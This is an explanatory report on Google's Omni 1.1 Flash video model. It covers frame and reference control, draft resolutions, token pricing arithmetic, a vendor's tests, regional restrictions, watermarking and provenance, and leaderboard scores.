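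### Choosing a last frame that the scene can reach

An easy way to make a last frame is to edit the first one with an image model, for example by turning a bus purple. In *Edited Endpoints as Partial Goals for Image-to-Video Generation*, Kim, Jo and Kim (2026) ran 103 prompts five times each, with and without the edited picture as a fixed last frame, and had an AI model judge the results. On Wan2.2-Turbo, a faster version of a later Wan model, fixing the last frame raised the share of videos that completed the requested change from 33.8% to 41.9%.

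Even when given the target picture, the model failed more often than it succeeded. It succeeded more often than without the picture, but the share of videos with substantial movement fell from 79.4% to 66.8%, and the background more often moved in one direction and then back again. On another model, HunyuanVideo-1.5, the score for sudden jumps rose from 3.5 to 13.0.

The researchers trace these faults partly to the unedited parts of the last image. In the bus example, the road and buildings are in the same place in both images, so if the camera starts to follow the bus, it has to come back before the clip ends. When the researchers fixed only the edited part of the last image, Wan2.2-Turbo completed 42.9% of the changes, about as many as before, and 76.7% of its videos had substantial movement.

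A further experiment again fixed the whole last frame but replaced its background with one the model had generated itself. Wan2.2-Turbo's videos regained their movement and had fewer background reversals. The result therefore depends both on how much of the last image the user fixes and on whether the scene could plausibly reach that image.

Google documents no way to fix only part of a frame in Omni, but users can choose images that account for this limit. Runware recommends using two pictures with the same camera position and framing, and including the words "no camera movement" in the prompt. Without those words, according to Runware, Omni tends to add a drift that conflicts with the fixed frames. This seems to be the conflict that Kim and colleagues measured. For a moving shot, it would make more sense to create the last image from the camera's intended final position.

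Runware also suggests using the prompt to describe how the first image changes into the last, since the model already has both images. Its sample prompt for furnishing an empty room describes how each item arrives, with a sofa settling against the wall and a rug unrolling across the floor. For several changes in sequence, Runware suggests a clip of 8 to 10 seconds. This is a vendor's advice based on a few examples, but it is easy to try.

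### References

A fixed frame appears in the clip, while a reference guides what the model generates. If a user supplies a photograph of a woman at a rainy bus stop as the first frame, the clip opens on that photograph. If the user supplies it as a reference, the model can put the same woman on a sunny beach and show her from another angle.

To reproduce a person's face, for example, Wan's software adds extra frames before the start of the video and puts pictures of the face in them. The model then generates the video in the frames that follow, so the reference pictures are outside the clip's timeline, unlike a fixed frame. Omni may work differently.

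Omni's image references can show a style as well as a person or an object. One prompt in Google's guide takes the style from one image and a walking woman from another. A longer example uses six images, for three people and the object each one holds, and introduces each person with their object at a set time. Google Cloud allows up to ten images in a prompt.

Users can combine a first frame with a reference. For example, a video can open on a picture of a street and have a woman shown in the reference walk through it. Google's guide has no example that combines references with both a first and a last frame, and Runware's service rejects any request that combines fixed frames with references. Google also suggests telling the model not to use reference images "as literal initial frames", presumably because it sometimes does.

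Omni 1.1 can also use video references, which the June preview accepted but did not process correctly. Developers can supply up to three clips of up to three seconds each. A three-second clip gives the model 72 frames, which could show all sides of a turning suitcase or the way a person walks. The model ignores any sound in these clips, and the API doesn't accept separate audio references, so developers can't supply a sample of an actor's voice.

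The model also has to distinguish a reference video from a video to edit. Artlist's *Gemini Omni 1.1* (2026), an update log from a company that offers the model, acknowledges that uploaded videos could behave unpredictably until a September update let users choose between the two roles. Some companies left the feature out. Segmind's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash*, for example, lists reference videos as removed from its version.

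### Three dancers in one video

Google demonstrates video references with a prompt that uses three videos of dancers, pictures of a dog, an octopus and a bear, and a picture of a large open space. The dog should perform the classical dance from one video, the octopus the hip hop from another and the bear the breakdance from the third, together in one continuous shot.

Google's guide allows three video references, but warns in the next line that prompts with several videos may give worse or unexpected results. It also lists "Referencing or reasoning across multiple videos" as unsupported.

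The warning may be about prompts that relate one video to another. In the demonstration, each animal copies a single clip, so the model never has to compare the dances. It would have to if a user asked for the bear to repeat the octopus's steps half a beat later, or for the events between two clips. This reading mostly reconciles the two documents, but the word "referencing" plainly covers the demonstration too. Google hasn't clarified the warning, which could also be left over from the preview.

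The demonstration also departs from the guide's advice that video references work best with likenesses, because it takes the animals' appearance from the pictures and only their movement from the videos. Each clip lasts at most three seconds, so the model has to repeat or invent steps in any longer video. It has to create one soundtrack that suits three styles of dance.

Google doesn't say how many attempts the demonstration took. A developer who needs dependable results may do better to generate each dancer separately and combine the clips in an editing program.

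## Draft previews, upscaling and cost

Users often need several attempts to get a shot right, and developers pay for each one. Omni 1.1 Flash added a cheap 360p setting for drafts, as well as 1080p and 4K for finished work. A draft saves more money the more closely the final clip resembles it. In a small test by Segmind, the 360p draft was a different take from the higher-resolution versions.

### Four output sizes

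Developers choose the video's resolution with a `resolution` field in the request. If they leave it out, the model returns 720p, which was the only option in the June preview.

| Size | Pixels in a wide frame | Compared with 720p |
|---|---|---|
| 360p | 640 × 360 | One quarter |
| 720p | 1,280 × 720 | – |
| 1080p | 1,920 × 1,080 | 2.25 times |
| 4K | 3,840 × 2,160 | 9 times |

Google's developer guide labels 1080p and 4K as "upscaled", meaning that the model generates a smaller video and software enlarges it. The guide doesn't specify the original size, but Segmind's measurements suggest 720p. The guide recommends downloading files over 4 MB, which it associates with sizes above 720p, from a link instead of receiving them in the server's response.

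A 360p clip is large enough to judge the framing, the order of events and the main movements, but not fine texture. In its launch post, Google demonstrates the draft setting with a microscope view of diatoms, tiny algae with patterned glassy shells, using a prompt that includes "sharp details". A shell that spans a tenth of the picture's width is 64 pixels wide at 360p, which is low resolution for an intricate pattern.

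### What upscaling can and cannot add

Enlarging a 720p frame to 4K means replacing each pixel with a block of nine. Copying the same colour nine times looks blocky, and blending neighbouring colours looks soft. AI upscalers estimate the missing detail. Developers usually train them on sharp videos and shrunken copies of them, adjusting the network until its enlargements come close to the originals. The network learns, for example, that a certain brownish smudge usually comes from separate hairs, and it produces hairs.

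Upscaling is difficult because different originals can shrink to the same pixel. Suppose a thin black line runs down a grey wall. On a brightness scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), a row of three pixels could be 0, 150, 150 if the line is on the left, or 150, 150, 0 if it is on the right. Both rows average to 100, so the small version is the same.

If both positions are equally likely, an upscaler can output their average, 75, 150, 75, which blurs the line on both sides and is always wrong by 75 in two pixels. Or it can draw a sharp line in one position, which is exactly right half the time and otherwise wrong by 150 in two pixels. A common way to score such errors is to square and add them. The blurred line then always scores 11,250. The sharp line looks more like a real photograph, but its error averages 22,500, twice as much.

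Most viewers would prefer the sharp guess for fur or leaves, because nobody knows where each hair should be. It is a worse choice for a number plate, because a sharp but wrong digit is more misleading than a blurred one.

Video gives an upscaler more information than a single picture. As the camera moves, the line falls differently across the pixels of successive frames, and software can combine those frames to locate the line. The software also has to place the line consistently from frame to frame, or the line will jump from side to side and the wall will seem to shimmer.

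Generated video also has no sharper original for an upscaler to recover. Several frames of a phone recording might together reveal the letters on a distant sign, but if Omni generated the sign as a smudge, an upscaler can only make letters up. Larger mistakes, such as a hand with six fingers, will still be there in 4K.

Google hasn't explained how Omni's upscaler works. Google's three 4K demonstrations show swimming fish, a chipmunk and maple leaves. An upscaler can invent natural textures like these without viewers noticing, so small print or distant faces in a crowd would be a harder test.

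### From tokens to dollars

According to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, a million tokens of video output cost $17.50, and a second of 720p video counts as 5,792 tokens. The price per second is therefore 5,792 × $17.50 ÷ 1,000,000, or about $0.101. The rest of this table uses the same calculation with the page's token counts for the other three sizes.

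| Size | Tokens per second | Price per second | 10 seconds | 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360p | 1,931 | $0.034 | $0.34 | $1.35 |
| 720p | 5,792 | $0.101 | $1.01 | $4.05 |
| 1080p | 8,688 | $0.152 | $1.52 | $6.08 |
| 4K | 17,376 | $0.304 | $3.04 | $12.16 |

These figures agree with the rounded per-second prices of $0.03, $0.10, $0.15 and $0.30 in Atlas Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 Pricing* (2026), which took them from the table in Google's launch post. The rounding matters most for drafts. A thousand ten-second clips at 360p cost $338, compared with $300 at the rounded price.

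The token counts look more like a price scale than a measure of what the model processes. A second of 1080p video counts as exactly 1.5 times as many tokens as a second of 720p, and a second of 4K as 3 times as many, although the frames have 2.25 and 9 times as many pixels. Each 4K pixel therefore costs a third as much as a 720p pixel, which makes sense if enlarging a video takes less computing than generating it. A 360p draft costs a third as much as 720p video but has a quarter of the pixels, so it costs about a third more per pixel.

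Google Cloud's specification for the model sets a maximum of 57,920 output tokens, which is exactly ten seconds of video at 720p. It also lists 4K as a supported resolution, but ten seconds of 4K video is billed as 173,760 tokens, so the limit presumably applies to the 720p video before upscaling.

Inputs are cheap by comparison, at $1.50 per million tokens. An image counts as 1,120 tokens and costs less than a fifth of a cent. Video input counts as 5,792 tokens per second, so a ten-second video costs about nine cents. Uploading that video and editing it at 720p costs about $1.10 in total. Any text the model produces, including its reasoning, costs $9.00 per million tokens.

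Google Cloud charges only for requests that succeed, but a clip with visible errors, such as an actor with a third arm, still counts as a success and costs the same as a good one. Omni 1.1 also offers fewer ways to save than Google's text models. *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash pricing* (Adi, 2026) notes that it has no free tier and no batch discount. The batch discount halves the price of many text models for jobs that can wait, and would have suited drafts that a studio could leave running overnight.

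Veo 3.1 Fast is cheaper than Omni for 1080p video with sound, at $0.12 per second, and costs about the same at 720p and 4K. The full Veo 3.1 model costs $0.40 per second at 720p or 1080p and $0.60 per second at 4K. Veo costs less for silent video, but Google lists only one price for Omni at each resolution, which includes sound.

### What a longer scene costs

The 40-second prices in the table assume that Google charges only for the new footage in each extension, which its guide and price list don't state. On the Agent Platform, the returned file also includes the earlier footage. If Google charged for the whole file each time, a developer building a 40-second scene would pay for 10, 20, 30 and then 40 seconds, or 100 seconds in all. At 720p that would be $10.14 instead of $4.05.

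Extending a video probably uses output tokens only for the new seconds. If the old footage also counted, the first full extension would produce a 20-second file of 115,840 tokens at 720p, twice the output limit. Atlas Cloud and Adi also count only the new seconds, though neither shows an actual bill.

The prior footage probably counts as input, because the model has to process it. If so, three extensions with ten seconds of prior footage each would add about $0.26, bringing the 720p scene to $4.31. Google Cloud lists the same video input rate for every resolution, so the cost of a 360p scene would also rise by $0.26, from $1.35 to $1.61.

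The sample code for scene extension in Google's launch post sets the resolution to 360p, so developers can draft a whole story cheaply before paying for a higher-resolution version. But Google doesn't explain what happens if someone extends a 360p video and requests 4K. It is safest to assume they would have to start again from the first clip and pay for all four segments at the higher rate.

### A budget for drafting

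Suppose a developer wants a ten-second clip in 4K and expects to need four attempts. At the rounded prices, making all four in 4K costs $12.00. Making four drafts at 360p for $1.20 and then one 4K final for $3.00 costs $4.20. At the unrounded prices, the totals are $12.16 and $4.39, so drafting first saves 64%.

Google encourages this approach. Its launch post describes an app called The Draft Room, which makes three or four 360p versions of a shot, varying one thing at a time, and shows them side by side.

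The calculation assumes that the single 4K take will be good, which would be reasonable if that take were a larger copy of the best draft. If the model instead generates a new take, it can still go wrong even though the developer has chosen a promising prompt.

### Segmind's comparison of the four sizes

Segmind, which sells access to Omni and so has an interest in how customers see the model, tested this at the end of August 2026. Not all of its findings were flattering. It made ten clips for $7.30 and used only one prompt to compare the sizes, so the results are useful as an early check but can't show how the model usually behaves.

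The prompt describes a camera moving slowly towards a watchmaker's hands as they lower a tiny gear into an open watch. Segmind generated a five-second clip at each of the four sizes with the same random seed, then compared frames from the same moments in each. A correlation of 1 means the light and dark areas follow exactly the same pattern, while a value near 0 means they are unrelated.

| Time in clip | 360p and 720p | 720p and 1080p | 720p and 4K |
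|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.721 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 1.5 s | 0.725 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 3.5 s | 0.475 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 4.5 s | 0.441 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The three larger clips were almost certainly the same take at different sizes. A 4K frame that Segmind shrank to 720p differed from the 720p clip by an average of 4.58 brightness levels out of 255, or less than 2%. Segmind attributes the difference to file compression.

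The 360p draft was fairly similar to the others at first and became less so as the clip went on. Even the score of 0.72 may overstate the similarity, because any two videos of hands at a lit workbench will have some bright and dark areas in common. Segmind didn't make two 720p takes with different seeds, which would have shown how similar unrelated takes of this prompt tend to be.

Using the same seed probably didn't help because a smaller video needs fewer random numbers, arranged differently. Google could have made matching drafts by generating them at 720p and shrinking them, but this would have taken as much computing as a normal clip.

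Segmind concludes from the test that 1080p and 4K give buyers "resolution rather than detail". The correlations don't establish this, because the software has to bring a 4K frame and a 720p frame to the same size to compare them, and shrinking the larger one averages away the fine detail the upscaler added. An excellent upscaler and a poor one could both score 0.999. Segmind's enlarged crops of the watch are better evidence. In them, 720p was clearly sharper than 360p, but 4K looked no better than 1080p. That was one person's judgement of one shot, although a watch is a sensible subject because it has many tiny parts.

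### Segmind's prices and Google's

Segmind also reported that Omni 1.1 cost 24.7% more than the previous version for five seconds of video at 720p, but Google's own price didn't rise. Google's price list for the June preview has the same 5,792 tokens per second and $17.50 per million tokens, and *Bringing speed and strong cost performance to the market with Gemini Omni* (Gerstenhaber, 2026) announced the same $0.10 per second.

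The increase came from Segmind, as its bills for the watchmaker clips show.

| Five-second clip | Segmind's charge | Google's price for the video | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360p | $0.216 | $0.169 | 24.0 s |
| 720p | $0.639 | $0.507 | 34.4 s |
| 1080p | $0.955 | $0.760 | 51.0 s |
| 4K | $1.906 | $1.520 | 275.9 s |

Segmind seems to have added exactly 25% to Google's price. Dividing its charge for each clip by 1.25 gives 0.4 cents more than Google's price for the video at all four sizes, and Google would charge about that much for the prompt and a few hundred tokens of reasoning. Segmind apparently added nothing for the older model, since it charged $0.512, only half a cent more than Google's price for the video. Developers who bought directly from Google paid no more for 720p after the August release than before it.

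Segmind's post recommends drafting at 720p, claiming that it costs a fifth as much as 4K and takes a twelfth of the time. But by the post's own measurements, 720p drafts cost a third as much and take an eighth of the time. The recommendation still makes sense with these smaller savings.

### "Up to 60% faster"

Google says in its launch post that 360p previews generate "up to 60% faster" than 720p. According to a footnote, the figure is based on "system throughput", which is the amount of work Google's computers complete in a given time, not how long one user waits.

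Suppose a server can finish ten 720p clips or sixteen 360p drafts a minute, so its throughput is 60% higher for drafts. If it makes clips one at a time, each draft takes 62.5% as long as a 720p clip, and a wait of 34.4 seconds would fall to 21.5. But the server might instead work on many clips at once and fit in more of the smaller ones, in which case it could complete 60% more drafts without finishing any single draft sooner.

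Segmind waited 24.0 seconds for the five-second draft and 34.4 seconds for the 720p version. That is 30% less time, or 43% more clips per minute if it requested them one after another. The result fits a claim of "up to" 60%, but it compares only one clip of each size. A three-second draft of another shot took 26.5 seconds, longer than the five-second one, so other delays affect the wait. These could include queues, prompt processing and the connection through Segmind's service.

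The 4K version took much longer than the others. It took four minutes longer than the 720p version, while the 1080p version took only about 17 seconds longer. At these speeds, four 4K takes in a row would take 18.4 minutes. Four drafts followed by one 4K take would take 6.2 minutes with 360p drafts or 6.9 minutes with 720p drafts. Most of the time saved comes from avoiding repeated 4K runs, and drafting at 360p instead of 720p saves only another 42 seconds.

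### What else Segmind tried

The other clips were single attempts at different features. For first and last frame control, Segmind used two pictures of a perfume bottle, one in flat grey light and one with a golden glow and a low haze. It made the second by editing the first, so the bottle was in the same position in both. The lighting changed smoothly in one shot, and the clip ended on the correct image. The large brand name on the bottle remained readable, but the small print under it turned into gibberish as soon as the light began to change, and upscaling wouldn't have restored it.

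Working from a reference image of a woman, Omni kept her short grey hair, the crescent-shaped scar above her eyebrow and the details of her red jacket when it moved her from a plain studio to a rainy alley at night. She was supposed to walk through the alley, but she stood still. In another clip, a street vendor was supposed to toss noodles in a wok. The wok and flames looked excellent, but the vendor never appeared. Segmind concluded that the model is better at showing a described subject than at performing a described action. Two failures are weak evidence for this, but they are a good reason to check the action before paying for 4K.

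The clips' average volume ranged from −56.5 decibels in a quiet studio scene to −29 in the noodle market. Some difference is appropriate, since the studio prompt asked for a soft hum and the market prompt for a roaring burner. But even the loudest moment in the studio clip reached only −42.9 decibels. Anyone joining several clips would need to adjust their volume first.

### Choosing between 360p and 720p drafts

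If Segmind's result holds for other prompts, 360p drafts are better for comparing prompts than for choosing a take. They can show that Omni keeps cutting away too early or leaves out the noodle vendor, but not the exact performance in the larger clip. The Draft Room varies one thing at a time, but its versions also differ by chance. If a draft with a new camera instruction looks better, the instruction may have helped or the take may have been lucky. Making several drafts with each wording would help separate the two, and is affordable at 34 cents for ten seconds.

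The advantage of a 720p draft is that the same take may be available in 4K. The table compares three ways to get a ten-second 4K clip at Google's prices.

| Approach | Cost | What the 4K clip shows |
|---|---|---|
| Four 4K takes | $12.16 | The best of the four takes |
| Four 720p takes, then one 4K run with the best take's seed | $7.10 | The best take, if the seed reproduces it |
| Four 360p drafts, then one 4K run | $4.39 | A new take |

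The middle option requires setting the seed. Segmind's service has a field for it, but Google's developer guide to Omni doesn't mention one. Someone who calls the model directly through Google may therefore have no documented way to repeat a 720p take at a larger size.

The cheapest option in the table can also cost more than it seems. Suppose that half of all 4K takes are good enough to keep (again an invented figure). Without drafts, a developer would need two takes on average and spend $6.08. Four 360p drafts add $1.35, so they save money only if they improve the prompt enough to raise the 4K success rate above about 64%. This is quite possible for a complicated prompt that needs work, but if the prompt already works well, the developer might as well skip the drafts.

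Google documented no way to upscale a chosen draft with Omni 1.1. The developer guide lists five tasks: generating video from text, from an image or from references, editing a video, and extending one. A developer could try requesting a 4K edit that changes nothing else, but each edit produces a new video and may alter the parts it is supposed to keep.

Adi recommends generating drafts in 360p and upscaling the best ones. With Omni 1.1, the upscaling required another company's software or a program on the developer's own computer. Upscaling to 4K is also harder from 360p than from 720p, because each pixel has to become 36 pixels instead of nine. Google did sell upscaling for still images made with Imagen 4, its image model, at $0.06 each. Even if that service accepted video frames, enlarging the 240 frames of a ten-second clip would cost $14.40, almost five times the price of a new 4K clip,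 and upscaling each frame separately could make the picture flicker.

Segmind suggests generating the final clip at 720p and enlarging it on the user's own computer. At Google's prices, this saves $2.03 on a ten-second clip compared with requesting 4K output, not counting the software's price or running time. It also ensures that the enlarged clip is the take the user approved.

Developers can also make and correct the first and last frames in an image model before generating any video, then use those frames for both the draft and the final clip. Segmind paid about four cents for each image made this way. The movement between the frames may still change, but the opening and closing images will stay the same at every size.

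## Who could use the model and what Google restricted

Google released Omni 1.1 Flash to developers, businesses and paying subscribers on August 27, 2026. Developers got a finished release, while businesses on Google Cloud got a preview. People in most of Europe could not use the model to edit their own footage, and nobody could use it to change what a person says in an existing recording.

### Access on the first day

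Developers could use the model through the Gemini API and Google AI Studio, and businesses through the Agent Platform. Subscribers to Google's paid consumer plans, Google AI Plus, Pro and Ultra, could use it in Google Flow. The announcement mentions only one of the new features, scene extension, for the Gemini app. It doesn't mention YouTube, where people had been able to use the first Omni model for free.

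Google described the Flow release as global, but according to its help page for Flow, users must be at least 18, have a paid plan and be in a supported region. Google's *Where you can use Flow* includes the UK, Switzerland and EU countries, and warns that features may differ by country. The features may also have arrived gradually. Agentpedia, a developer guide website, mentions an Ultra subscriber who couldn't find scene extension in Flow on the first day.

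The Gemini app is simpler to use than the API but accepts fewer files. A prompt in the app can include one video and up to five images, according to Google's *Generate videos with Gemini Apps*, compared with three videos and ten images on the Agent Platform.

Google fully supports the model only in English. A subscriber could write prompts in Japanese, for example, but Google hasn't evaluated how well the model works in other languages.

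### Finished product or preview

Google's release notes for the Gemini API listed Omni 1.1 Flash as generally available, meaning developers could build products on it. On the same day, Google Cloud listed it as a preview and put "preview" at the end of the model's name. Google hasn't explained the difference.

Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* exempts a list of models on the Agent Platform, including "Gemini Omni Flash 1.1", from its restrictions on previews, so an advertising agency could make an advert with Omni and broadcast it. Without the exemption, the preview label would have barred customers from using the model for commercial or production purposes, or showing its output to anyone outside their company.

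The exemption covers only those two restrictions. Google Cloud's general terms for unfinished products still apply, and Google may still change or withdraw the model suddenly. An agency that needs one advert keeps the finished file, so this risk matters less to it than to a company whose app sends Omni thousands of requests a day. Such a company had a reason to choose the Gemini API, though it couldn't reserve computing capacity there in advance (known as provisioned throughput).

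Google Cloud also lists "global" as the only supported region, so businesses apparently couldn't choose where Google processed their videos, even if they had rules about where their data could go.

### The partners' praise

Google's launch post lists four companies as customers already using Omni Flash in production through the Agent Platform. Adobe had added it to Firefly, its set of AI tools for images and video. Figma offered it in Weave, where design teams build and compare AI-generated media on a shared canvas. Runway, which also develops its own video models, offered it to its users, and GMI Cloud sold access to it alongside other companies' models.

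Their comments are promotional, since Google chose them and all four companies have a reason to praise Omni, which they offer to their own customers. None includes a measurement. Only Figma's mentions features that were new in August (extensions, better reference material and 4K), so the others may be based on the June preview.

GMI Cloud's head of marketing made the most specific claim, praising Omni's accuracy for educational videos and saying that "the details hold up under scrutiny". But Google DeepMind admitted that the model has trouble with text, and Segmind ran into this too, so a teacher who wants a labelled diagram of a cell should still check the labels.

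Adobe and Runway's adoption of Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash is better evidence than the praise, because both companies had other video models to offer and still thought their users would want this one.

### What Google blocked

The table lists the main restrictions in Google's developer guide and the reasons Google has given for them in that guide, its launch posts and its model card.

| Blocked | Where | Google's reason |
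|---|---|---|
| Editing a voice | Everywhere | It is still testing how to offer this responsibly |
| Uploading audio as a reference | Everywhere | None |
| Uploading and editing images of certain recognisable people | Everywhere | None |
| Editing or extending an uploaded video | European Economic Area, Switzerland, UK | None |
| Uploading and editing images of minors | European Economic Area, Switzerland, UK | None |

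Google DeepMind disclosed in the May model card that Omni Flash can change people's speech when it edits a video, but the company was restricting this "for now" while it worked out how to release it safely. The August guide lists voice editing as unsupported and gives no date for a change.

Google doesn't describe the harm it has in mind, but it is probably the misuse of genuine recordings, such as changing one sentence in a speech by a company's chief executive. The face, the room and the rest of the speech would be real, so viewers would have much less reason to suspect the video than one generated entirely by a model. The Next Web reported that other coverage read the decision as a deliberate step back from editing people's voices without their consent.

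Google made an exception in its consumer products for people who want to use their own voice. They can create an avatar, a digital version of themselves that looks and sounds like them. To set one up, they must record themselves and read a series of numbers aloud, according to The Next Web. This presumably makes it harder to enrol someone else from an old video, which is unlikely to include the right numbers.

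The restriction on voices doesn't cover all sound. One prompt in Google's May announcement adds harp notes to a real video whenever a person touches a fern. In July, Google's *Generate higher quality AI video clips and edit any video* (2026) suggested using Omni to remove a background siren from a recording. That post was about Google Vids, the company's video editor for workplaces.

It also does not prevent people from choosing what a character says. Google DeepMind's product page describes how users can film themselves, supply a picture of a character and get a video in which the character matches their movements and dialogue. If the picture shows a real person, the main obstacle is the block on "certain recognizable people".

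Google doesn't define that phrase, so it's unclear whether it covers a city councillor, someone who was briefly famous, or someone who died in 1850. The filter also seems to block people it shouldn't. Some Flow users have complained that videos with their own avatars failed for weeks because the system treated them as prominent people, and one said they couldn't generate historical figures either. A few complaints don't show how often this happens, but a filter that looks for famous faces will reject some ordinary people who resemble them.

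The ban on audio references is broader than the ban on voice editing. Google may have imposed it partly because a voice sample could help someone imitate the speaker, but it also stops developers from uploading other sounds, such as a drumbeat for a dancer to follow.

Omni has filters that check both the prompt and the finished video. Checking the video is useful because a harmless-looking prompt can produce a video that breaks Google's rules. The filters vary by region, and Google hasn't published how they differ.

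### Uploaded videos in Europe and parts of the United States

The regional bans apply in 32 countries: the 30 in the European Economic Area (the EU's 27 members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the UK. People there can still edit and extend videos that Omni has generated, but not videos they filmed themselves. This removes one of the two main reasons to choose Omni over Veo, at least for real footage.

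The ban on images of minors covers family uses, such as animating a photograph of a child's birthday party. Outside these countries, Google's guide has no general ban on such images, though the safety filters and usage policy still apply.

Some of Google's consumer and workplace products exclude more places. People in "some US states" also can't upload videos for editing in the Gemini app. Google's July post about Vids names two states, Texas and Illinois. The developer guide lists no US states, so a developer in Chicago could apparently use the API to edit a video that they couldn't edit in Vids.

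Google gives no reason for these regional limits, but privacy law is a plausible one. Texas and Illinois have laws that limit how companies collect data about people's faces and voices, and European data protection law is also strict about such data. An uploaded video may show many people who never consented. But privacy law can't be the full explanation, because users in Europe can still upload a photograph of an adult and have Omni animate it.

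Agentpedia warns that an edit may finish quickly but return an empty result, and says a regional restriction is the likely cause. Google's guide applies the bans to "users" in the listed countries but doesn't explain whether that means developers or their customers. It is therefore unclear whether the bans apply to an American company whose editing app has customers in Paris.

### SynthID and Content Credentials

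Google marks Omni's videos in two ways. One is SynthID, a watermark made of changes to the video itself that are too small for viewers to notice but form a pattern Google's detection software can find.

Content Credentials are a record that accompanies the video file and follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The record can show which tool made the video and how it was later edited. To protect the record, the software calculates a short fingerprint of the video and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone alters the video afterwards, its fingerprint no longer matches the signed one.

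| | SynthID | Content Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | In the picture | In a record with the file |
| What it can show | That AI made or edited the video | Which tool made it, and later edits |
| Who can read it | People with access to a SynthID detector | Anyone with software that supports the standard |
| Omni in the Gemini app, Flow and YouTube | Yes | Yes |
| Omni in the Gemini API | Yes | Not mentioned in Google's guide |

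The record gives much more information than the watermark, but a copy of the video can lack it. The watermark is part of the picture, so it is copied along with it. However, someone who uses Omni only to correct the colours in a real video may get the same kind of watermark as someone who invents an entire event.

Developers' videos may therefore carry only the watermark. Google could probably add the records too, since it has added them to images. Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* announced them for images made with Nano Banana Pro, including on Vertex AI, since renamed the Agent Platform.

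The public can check a video for SynthID in the Gemini app. Google announced in May that the check would also be available in Chrome and Google Search, where it works for images, video and audio, according to Quartz (2026). Google (2026) announced a detection service on the Agent Platform for companies that need to check many files, which also looks for content from other popular models.

### How reliable the marks are

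By May 2026, Google had used SynthID to mark more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio, according to *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026). These figures, which Google published, count the marks it has applied, not the ones that a detector later finds.

To judge a detector, people need to know how often it misses a marked video and how often it flags an unmarked one. Google's developer guide, product page and May model card give neither rate for Omni.

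Both rates matter because most videos on a large website may carry no watermark. Suppose a site checks a million videos, 10,000 of them watermarked, using a detector that finds 99% of the watermarked videos and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest (both rates are invented). The detector would correctly flag 9,900 videos and miss 100. It would also flag 990 unmarked videos, so about one in eleven of its warnings would be wrong.

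A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because a video without SynthID may be real or may come from a model that doesn't use the watermark. A positive result doesn't necessarily mean that a Google model made the video, since The Next Web reported in May that OpenAI had also adopted SynthID.

### The EU's rule on marking

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can read, so that others can detect it as artificial. The method has to be effective and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user supplied are exempt. That exception might cover a small colour correction but not an edit that makes a mirror ripple like liquid.

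The duty began to apply on August 2, 2026, 25 days before the release of Omni 1.1. A later amendment gave systems already on the market by August 2 until December 2 to comply. Omni 1.1 could have used the extra time only if it counts as an update to the May system rather than a new one. This matters little in practice, because Google marked Omni's videos with SynthID from the start. Without published detection rates, it is hard to judge whether SynthID is reliable enough to satisfy the law.

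The same article also generally requires people who use these systems to disclose that any deepfake they publish is artificial. A deepfake is a realistic but false depiction of real people, places or events. Ordinary viewers wouldn't notice an invisible watermark, so a company that publishes a deepfake video also needs a visible or audible notice.

### Safety testing

Google DeepMind's May model card describes four kinds of safety work on Omni Flash. Automated tests and human reviewers monitored the model during and after training. Specialists from outside the development team tried to make it break the rules, a practice known as red teaming, and software did the same on a larger scale. The company also held ethics and safety reviews before the release. Google DeepMind looked for both deliberate misuse and harmful results from innocent requests.

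The card describes the testing process but gives no results. It omits the number of attacks the testers tried, the share that succeeded and the kinds of harmful video that were hardest to prevent.

Google updated its existing Omni Flash model card on August 27, the day it released Omni 1.1, according to Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*. It did not publish a separate card for the new version. According to Agentpedia, the updated card also covers version 1.1 and still describes the model's abilities without scores. Agentpedia mentions no new safety results for the features added in August, such as continuing an uploaded video of a real person.

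## How the model compared with its rivals

In blind votes, Omni 1.1 Flash ranked among the best video models available in August 2026, but several rivals scored so close to it that the order among them meant little. The main ones were Seedance, from TikTok's owner ByteDance; MiniMax H3, from the Chinese company MiniMax; Alibaba's Wan; and Kuaishou's Kling. Most tests compared single short clips, and several covered the original Omni Flash instead of the August version.

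### How votes become a score

The best-known ranking comes from Arena, a website formerly called LMArena. People see two unlabelled videos that different models made from the same prompt, and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into a score for each model.

Arena uses a Bradley–Terry model for several of its other rankings, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), and presumably for the video rankings too. This method gives each competitor a strength and assumes that the ratio between two strengths equals the odds that one beats the other. If model A beats model B in 60% of votes (odds of 1.5 to 1), and B beats C just as often, the predicted odds for A against C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or a 69% win rate, even if nobody has compared the two. The single score doesn't show what a model is good or bad at. A model that is excellent at landscapes and poor at faces gets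 a middling score, which depends on what voters ask for.

On the usual scale, a model that leads another by *d* points should win this share of the votes between them:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

In early September 2026, the top model on Arena's text-to-video board had 1,515 points, and OpenAI's best model, ten places lower, had 1,367. With a gap of 148 points, voters comparing the two should prefer the leader's video about 70% of the time (1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−148/400))) and OpenAI's about 30%.

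Chance also affects the scores. Arena gave a margin of error of 15 points for the leader, which had 1,777 votes. A model that won half of that many votes would have a 95% margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points on its win rate, or about 16 points on Arena's scale.

### First in text-to-video, by four points

Arena added Omni 1.1 to its text-to-video and image-to-video boards on August 27, the day of its release. In early September, two Google models led the text-to-video board, one with 1,515 points from 1,777 votes and the other with 1,511 points from 21,934 votes. Going by the vote counts, the first was Omni 1.1 and the second was the original Omni Flash, which had been receiving votes since June.

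A four-point lead means winning 50.6% of votes, and distinguishing that from a tie would take about 29,000 direct votes between the two models. The small lead isn't surprising, because most of what Google added in August gives users more control over a video, and someone who types a prompt and watches one clip doesn't use any of it.

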